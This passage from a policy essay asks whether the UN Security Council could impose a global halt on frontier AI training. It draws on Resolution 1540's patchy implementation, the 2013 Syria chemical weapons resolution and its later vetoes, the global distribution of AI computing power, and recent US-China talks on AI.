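Governments update their reports much less often. They had submitted 539 reports, 354 of them updates, or fewer than two updates per country in twenty-one years. Only two states sent additional information between March 2024 and August 2025. The count of 185 governments that have reported would include one that described its laws in 2005 and has sent nothing since.

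A small group of experts uses the reports and other official sources to fill in a *matrix* for each state, a long table with a row for each measure the resolution calls for, such as a ban on private individuals making biological weapons. One column shows the legal basis and another the penalties. The Committee says the matrices are meant for organising assistance, not for measuring compliance, but they are the best available record covering every country.

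By the 2022 comprehensive review, the experts had recorded 61% of the possible measures on nuclear weapons, 58% on chemical weapons and 50% on biological weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022), a small office that serves the Biological Weapons Convention, drew attention to these figures in a statement for the review. A measure may be unrecorded because a state has no such law, or only because the experts haven't found it. A country with no nuclear material also has little need for rules on storing it. Gaps in the biological measures are harder to excuse, since almost every country has hospitals or laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

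The resolution imposes the same duties for all three types of weapon, so its wording can't explain why biological controls lag. Part of the reason may be that the nuclear and chemical treaties have international agencies that send inspectors and help governments write laws, while the biological treaty has no inspectorate. Pathogens are also harder to control because they occur in nature. Frontier AI has neither a treaty nor an agency, so early compliance with a Council order on AI would probably be closer to the biological figure than to the nuclear or chemical ones.

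The next comprehensive review, due by December 2027, should provide newer figures. The experts have begun updating the matrices for it, and the Committee asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

### A mandate until 2032

On 30 November 2022, all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 2663, which extended the mandate of the 1540 Committee to 30 November 2032. States' duties under Resolution 1540 have no end date, so the renewal affected only the Committee and its experts. The Committee must conduct a comprehensive review after five years and another before the mandate ends, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022).

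A ten-year mandate protects the Committee from an annual vote like the one that ended the North Korea panel. But the British and American delegates complained that one Council member had blocked a stronger text. Britain had wanted the text to do more about the financing of proliferation. The resolution also required the Committee to review its rules for the experts by April 2023, and the United States hoped the review would bring the improvements missing from the text.

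Council members still disagreed about the experts in November 2025, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States said one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. Russia objected to what it saw as attempts to expand their work beyond their mandate.

Any Committee member, including an elected one, can block the experts' proposals by objecting. An AI inspectorate with a long mandate could be blocked in the same way. To prevent this, the resolution creating it would have to let inspectors travel, ask questions and publish their findings without asking the Committee's permission each time.

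### Why the gaps persist

Vague wording is one reason states don't fully carry out these orders. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws, and the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that countries disagree about what is appropriate. Model laws have helped them agree more closely. In 2011 the Council asked the 1540 Committee to consider preparing a technical guide, but the Committee didn't publish its first, a non-binding guide on export controls, until about fourteen years later.

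The vagueness also caused distrust. Reaching Critical Will reports that in the Council's 2007 debate, Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might allow actions contrary to the Charter. Precise duties would have addressed that complaint, but the resolution might then not have passed unanimously.

Many governments also lack people to do the work. South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru said in the same debate that reporting can be difficult for small states. Finding the right official is also a problem. A 2020 survey reached the Resolution 1540 contact points of 105 states and got 34 replies, and the Stimson Center says many of those officials were unclear about their role. By March 2026, 157 states had named a contact point. This is a necessary start, but the person named may lack the time or authority to do the work.

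Assistance is available, but the system for matching it with states that need it works slowly. In June 2025 the Committee listed 33 requests from 24 states. In 2024 it had invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers of help, and by the following August two states and one organisation had done so.

States face no penalty for falling short. In June 2024 the Committee wrote to the eight states that had never reported, and more than a year later eight states still had not reported. Penalties might not do much where a government can't staff an export control office, but they would probably get the attention of a government that could staff one and hasn't.

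The expert group is supposed to have nine members, but in March 2026 it had six, or one for every 32 countries, and the Committee had no chair. The experts have no agreed mandate to contact governments unprompted, and they can't advise each state on how best to carry out the resolution. Since all the resolution's requirements officially have equal weight, governments tend to start with whatever they already care about or can easily get help with. That seems a poor way to reduce risk, because a busy port with weak export controls matters far more than an incomplete report from a country with almost nothing to export.

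### A law and its enforcement

The matrix can show that a country has made an offence punishable by ten years in prison, but not whether customs officers can recognise the goods or whether anyone has ever been prosecuted. UNODA reports that officials at a Japanese-Philippine forum in Manila in March 2026 similarly said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a system by, and that how early officials spotted risks also mattered.

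Even passing the required laws can take years, as it did in Malaysia. In October 2003, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted to Italy and searched. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required states to control exports of sensitive goods. Malaysia passed a law to do so, the Strategic Trade Act, six years later, in 2010.

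In July 2025 the Malaysian government used that act to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. A law written to stop weapons proliferation therefore gave it a quick way to regulate AI hardware. But the permit rule covers only chips that leave or pass through the country, so it doesn't restrict how data centres in Malaysia use the chips they keep.

Companies can make up for some weak enforcement by states. The delivery company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials that it screens shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Chip sellers and cloud providers could run similar checks on customers who want to train large models, but they would be much less likely to do so if their home government opposed the halt.

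### Did the resolution produce the laws?

Defenders of Resolution 1540 reply that states passed more laws even though nobody threatened to punish them. The Committee's 2016 review supports this, finding that states had taken more legally binding measures since 2011, especially bans on non-state actors making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States had also made progress on securing materials and controlling exports, but many still had gaps.

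A parliament can ban private nuclear weapons quickly and with little opposition, whereas export controls cost money every year and annoy exporters. A training halt would be more like export controls, at least in countries that have AI companies.

Showing that the resolution caused the increase is harder. It bound every state on the same day, so there are no unbound states to compare with. Some states also had other reasons to pass these laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention already required its members to make chemical weapons a crime, countries hoping to join the European Union had to adopt its export controls, and the United States pressured others, including Malaysia. Entries in the matrix also increase as governments report more, even if the laws they report are old.

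A better test would cover only duties that no treaty imposed, such as controls on brokering sensitive goods. Researchers could check when each state adopted these duties and whether the bill or the minister presenting it mentioned Resolution 1540. On current evidence, the resolution probably led some governments to pass laws earlier than they otherwise would have and gave willing officials an argument to use with their parliaments. There is much less evidence that it improved enforcement.

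### Which gaps a halt would share

A training halt could avoid most of the vagueness. A limit of 10²⁵ operations leaves much less to interpret than the word "appropriate", and whether a government has the legal power to stop a training run is a yes-or-no question.

Lack of capacity should also matter less. Pathogens are kept in thousands of hospitals and universities, while a cluster that could reach the limit within a month needs thousands of chips and a large power supply. Most governments would have few or no such sites to supervise. Governments that do have one would need officials with technical skills that are scarce even in rich countries.

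The absence of penalties would weaken an AI training halt more than it has weakened Resolution 1540. A government gains almost nothing from letting terrorists acquire a nuclear weapon, so most want roughly what the resolution demands. But a country that hosted forbidden AI training could gain rent, investment and perhaps access to the finished model.

### Where the computing is

The Council would need only a few governments to comply for a halt to cover most current AI training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The paper estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world total, so these shares are approximate. Developers are also concentrated in a few countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from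 American organisations in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

University of Oxford researchers found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries in 2025. About thirty countries other than the United States and China therefore share the remaining 10% of computing power. If their shares were equal, the next three hosts would add one percentage point and the next eight just under three. At the other extreme, the next three could have the whole 10%. The table combines these limits with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI chips were equivalent to at least 15 million H100s around the end of 2025.

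| States that comply | Share of UN members | Share of AI computing covered | H100 equivalents left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1% | 90% | 1.5 million |
| Top five hosts | 3% | 91–100% | Up to 1.35 million |
| Top ten hosts | 5% | 93–100% | Up to 1.1 million |
| Only the 160 or so states without AI data centres | 83% | Almost none | Nearly 15 million |

A committee should measure the share of computing power in states that can enforce the halt. If it instead averaged compliance across countries, as the figures from the 1540 matrices do, it would give the last row a far better score than the first.

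Even that share could be misleading, because a dangerous training run needs a fixed amount of computation, not a fixed share of the world's chips. If the top ten hosts complied and had 98% of the computing power, the other 2% would be equivalent to 300,000 H100s. A developer that gathered a twentieth of those in one place could complete 10²⁵ operations in about eight days, at the rate MIRI's report assumes.

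### Moving to a weaker state

Developers already train models abroad to get around restrictions at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. The company had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

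If each of those 300 servers held eight chips as fast as an H100, the site could have reached 10²⁵ operations in about 50 days. The draft resolution above would not have required Malaysia to declare a site that small, so perhaps neither Malaysia nor China would have known about the run.

Only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, had national export control laws by March 2026, according to UNODA. Governments that have taken more than two decades to act on a duty they accept in principle may be slow to pass a law that would cost them data centre investment.

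Developers would probably go to countries with plenty of electricity and money but few rules on AI training, such as the Gulf states. In Abu Dhabi, for example, the Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI will use. The countries with the weakest records under Resolution 1540 may attract fewer developers, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, which many poor countries couldn't spare, and its owner would want reliable courts and a stable government.

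Home governments can limit relocation if they comply with the halt themselves. American companies own or rent much of the AI computing outside the United States, and American law could forbid them to use it for banned training. A locally owned cluster is harder to control when its owner rents it to a developer from a country outside the halt, or to one that has hidden its identity.

The length of the halt also matters. A two-week halt would end before anyone could build a new data centre abroad, though a developer might rent existing machines. A halt of several years would leave plenty of time to build, and the reward for hosting would grow the longer other countries' laboratories stayed shut.

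The Council could therefore ask all states for a basic law but concentrate its checks on the countries with the most chips and those where chip numbers are rising fastest. It could ask each of these countries to hold a drill in which the national authority orders a declared data centre to pause a training run and inspectors time how long that takes. With the 1540 Committee's present staff of six experts, each expert would follow five or six host countries instead of 32.

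## Could the Council make a US-Chinese agreement binding on everyone?

If the United States and China agreed on a training halt, it would cover roughly nine tenths of the world's AI computing. About thirty other countries share the rest, and on the endorsement view the Council would bind them to the US-Chinese terms. The best precedent is from September 2013, when the Council took thirteen days to turn an American-Russian plan for Syria's chemical weapons into a binding order.

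### Thirteen days in September 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, an ally of Russia. On 14 September, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. Syria deposited its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. On 19 September, it sent a list of its stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that carries out the convention.

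The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, set the timetable on 27 September. Inspections had to begin by 1 October. Syria had to destroy its equipment for making and loading the weapons by 1 November, and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. That evening, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 2118. The resolution annexed the OPCW's decision and decided that Syria "shall comply with all aspects" of it, according to the text reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria could still leave the convention on 90 days' notice, but leaving would no longer end its duty to comply.

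The OPCW's decision also left its Executive Council to set some of the intermediate deadlines by mid-November, so the Security Council had bound Syria to terms that another body had yet to write. A resolution on AI could likewise bind states to technical details of a US-Chinese agreement that the two governments had not yet settled, though other states would object more if only those two were writing them.

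The Syrian case is weaker evidence that the Council can bind unwilling outsiders. Syria's government had already accepted the plan, if only from fear of air strikes, just as Iran had negotiated the deal that the Council endorsed in Resolution 2231. Resolution 2118 imposed only light duties on other states, which had to stop their nationals buying chemical weapons or related goods from Syria and tell the Council if non-state groups acquired such weapons. Few governments wanted to do the things it prohibited, whereas many would want to keep a data centre open during a training halt.

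### A promise of penalties

In Resolution 2118, the Council made Syria's main obligations binding under the Namibia test without writing "acting under Chapter VII". It did so by finding that the use of chemical weapons in Syria, or anywhere else, was a threat to international peace and security, recalling members' duty under Article 25 to carry out its decisions, and using the verb "decides" for those obligations.

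Penalizing Syria would have required another Council vote, which Russia could have vetoed. In paragraph 21 the Council decided, if Syria did not comply, "to impose measures under Chapter VII", but the paragraph named no measures and gave nobody outside the Council the power to declare a breach.

The two sponsors described the resolution differently at the meeting recorded in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013). Kerry said the United States had sought and obtained a legally binding resolution that would be enforced. Lavrov said the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic coercion, and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". Both were right about the text. Russia had agreed to an order against its ally on the understanding that it could block the punishment later.

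### How enforcement ended

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of them left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014, a week before the deadline. An American vessel had neutralised 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material by August, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that the destruction of the declared stock was complete, a remarkable result for a country in the middle of a civil war.

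But Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons program, and chemical attacks continued. Reports of chlorine bombs began in April 2014, while ships were still loading the declared chemicals at Latakia. Syria could keep chlorine because it has many lawful uses, but using it as a weapon broke the Council's order. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible. In 2016 its investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and in October the investigators blamed the government for that attack too.

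Russia vetoed five draft resolutions on the subject during 2017, and China joined it in the first veto.

| Date | What the draft contained | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations, ban on helicopter sales to the government | 9–3–3 |
| 12 April | Condemnation of the Khan Shaykhun attack, demand for flight logs and access to air bases | 10–2–3 |
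| 24 October | One more year for the investigators | 11–2–2 |
| 16 November | A second attempt at a one-year renewal | 11–2–2 |
| 17 November | Thirty more days for the investigators | 12–2–1 |

The investigators' mandate lapsed that November, and the Council never imposed the measures it had promised in paragraph 21. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017 and struck again with Britain and France a year later, both times without the Council's authorization.

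Relations between Russia and the West collapsed in early 2014 over Crimea, yet ships kept removing Syria's chemical weapons, and the Council still agreed to appoint investigators the following year. Cooperation failed when those investigators blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for chemical attacks and other members asked for penalties. A US-Chinese halt might similarly survive a bad year in the wider relationship. It would be in much more danger if an inspector accused either country, or a close partner, of cheating.

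No state has a veto in the OPCW, so it carried on after the Council stopped. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible for attacks, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These were mild penalties, and the agency couldn't force Syria to reveal what it was hiding. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to chemical weapons, several times the number Assad had declared. Still, supporters of endorsement should want the underlying US-Chinese agreement to have its own inspectorate, with its own voting rules, so that a Security Council veto wouldn't end inspections.

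Once chemical weapons material had left Syria, it was out of the government's reach, whatever happened later in the Council. An AI resolution could also start with physical steps, such as declaring every large cluster and installing monitoring equipment, while the United States and China still agreed. This would help less than it did in Syria, because a halt leaves the chips in place and a government could resume training within days.

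### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about incidents, but they had not agreed to stop or limit any training.

The US-Chinese arrangement took shape in a week. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular economic and trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

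President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington, and both governments issued short statements as it ended. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and their wording is nearly identical. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", promised another exchange by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's description of the result as "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" seems fair.

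Neither statement mentions a halt, a limit on computing power or inspections, and no public account suggests that the leaders discussed a halt. On the morning of the summit, President Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In context, he meant that he wanted no new rules. Both leaderships had also treated calls for a slowdown as a trick. Trump called existential fears about AI a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese officials and state media said such warnings were meant to help the United States.

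In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

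Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, so that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which was only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't restrict what anyone may train.

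The two countries continued to compete that week. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

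The United States and China have agreed on less about AI than Washington and Moscow had about Syria's chemical weapons by 14 September 2013. Kerry and Lavrov had set a deadline for Syria to list its weapons and a date for eliminating them, and they understood that the matter would go to the Council. The AI arrangement contains only a telephone line for incidents that the Council could endorse. It could still lead to a broader agreement. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, though they didn't limit their missiles until 1972. The exchange on testing methods may prove more useful than the telephone line, because any halt with a capability trigger would need tests that both governments trusted.

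### What a resolution would add

If the United States and China agreed on a halt, they could send the text to the Council, as the United States and Russia did with their framework. The Council could then annex the text to a resolution and decide that all states must prevent training above the same limit.

The Council could also order every state to control exports. AI hardware passes through many countries, and most of them now restrict it because the United States asks them to or because their companies depend on American technology. Under a resolution, each government would have its own duty to refuse chips to any country that hosted forbidden training. Traders in countries with no view on AI could no longer lawfully supply them. The duty would also help governments defend their restrictions in trade disputes, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world treaty on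 trade in goods, has an exception for action that a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace.

Because Council decisions take priority over other treaties, the Council can also authorise actions that a treaty forbids, as it did in Resolution 2118 on Syria's chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, which created a legal difficulty for foreign navies collecting Syria's. In paragraph 10, the Council authorised states to acquire, transport and destroy the weapons, and Danish and Norwegian ships then carried them out of Latakia. In an AI halt, the Council could similarly authorise inspectors or a willing state to take custody of chips or a dangerous model, even where an investment treaty protected the owner.

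A resolution would also make the agreement harder to leave. Once the Council had ordered an open-ended halt, a new American president would need nine votes and the consent of the other four permanent members to end it lawfully. The United States could still break the order, but China would then have a stronger legal complaint, and other states would have a reason to act on it.

### What it would cost

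Washington and Beijing would need Britain, France and Russia not to veto the resolution. Britain and France want international rules on AI and would probably vote yes, though they might ask for a place in whatever body ran the halt. Russia could use its vote to bargain for access to chips, relief from sanctions or, as in 2013, weaker enforcement.

A Russian demand to leave out Chapter VII would weaken an AI halt more than it weakened Syria's disarmament. Syria had consented to disarm, but a country that had never agreed to close its data centres could argue that a halt without Chapter VII was interference in its domestic affairs.

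Any change that the other three permanent members obtained would also have to go back to the United States and China. Kerry and Lavrov could move quickly because the weapons belonged to a third country. American and Chinese negotiators would be trading away their own companies' work, and a clause that Britain or Russia reopened might already have taken them months to settle.

A binding order would also have to be public, because states can't obey an order they haven't read. Two governments can keep a threshold or a test method secret, but some developers would learn what to aim for from a published list of dangerous capabilities. The OPCW dealt with a milder version of this problem in Syria. The order was public, but the OPCW passed Syria's declarations to member states within five days under its confidentiality rules. Inspectors of data centres could protect company secrets in the same way.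 The limit on computing power would still have to be public, as would enough of the capability tests for other governments to believe the result.

Publicly going through the UN would be politically awkward for Trump, who told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He could present a deal with Xi as a personal achievement but would struggle to explain a UN resolution. China prefers the UN. Asked whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

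Flexibility may be the hardest thing for the United States and China to give up, because the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. The MIRI draft agreement would let American and Chinese officials change the limit between themselves. After a resolution, changing it for other states would require a Council vote, unless the Council had already authorized the joint body to adjust it. A sensible compromise would be to let that body move the limit within a set range, say 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, and have it report each change to the Council.

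### Would control of chips and markets be enough?

A sceptic would say that the two powers don't need the Council, because together they could control other countries' access to chips. American companies design most AI chips and own many of the data centres abroad, and China is the likeliest alternative supplier. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the best American chips they could buy because they were building their own, which he thought were probably many years behind. Chinese commentators expect American controls to speed up China's self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). If they are right, countries that the US refuses to supply will increasingly be able to buy from China. A US-Chinese agreement would close off that option. The two powers' control over chips would therefore be strongest when they agreed, which is also when a Council endorsement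 would become possible.

This objection is strong for a short halt. Nobody can build a large data centre in a few weeks, and the United States and China could cut off a country's chips, cloud services and export markets, so a few phone calls would probably be enough to make it comply. Negotiating a resolution might also take almost as long as the halt itself.

Over a halt of several years, refusing to sell new chips would leave a gap, because it does nothing about chips already installed. The United States and China aside, the world has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, enough for fifteen clusters of 100,000, and American law can't easily reach the locally owned chips. Washington and Beijing could threaten the host governments with sanctions, but a Council resolution would make it easier for reluctant countries to join in, as it did with Iran.

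China in particular might want a Council order. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China would be embarrassed to join the United States in denying chips to the countries it had promised to help. A Council order would let China say that it was carrying out a UN decision, and would give those countries at least a few elected members to lobby before the vote.

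A resolution therefore looks worth seeking if the halt is long and local owners hold a good share of the remaining chips, but not if the halt is short or Russia demands more than the outsiders' compliance is worth.

### Developments that would favour each view

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The endorsement view would gain most if they announced a numerical limit on training or mutual inspections of data centres, there or at a later meeting. Common tests for dangerous capabilities would help it less, as would a decision to send any joint text on AI to the Council, even only for information. Rapid growth in locally owned computing in other countries would also strengthen the case, because it would reduce what the US and China could achieve alone.

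The direct-order view depends on a crisis coming before a deal. The most likely such crisis may be a dangerous model from a third country, since neither the United States nor China would have a company of its own to protect. Both could vote within days for an order against that developer's government, and perhaps extend it to other states afterwards. An alert through the new incident channel about an American or Chinese model would be much less likely to lead to an order, because the government concerned would have strong reasons to keep the matter bilateral.

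The case for using another forum would be stronger if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits but wrote them into export licences and national law, or gave the job to a small new agency that other states could join. It would also be stronger if chipmakers built in reliable controls that let governments see or stop large training runs remotely. If Russia vetoed a text that both the US and China supported, that would settle the question for some time, because the two countries would then have to build their halt outside the Council or give it up.
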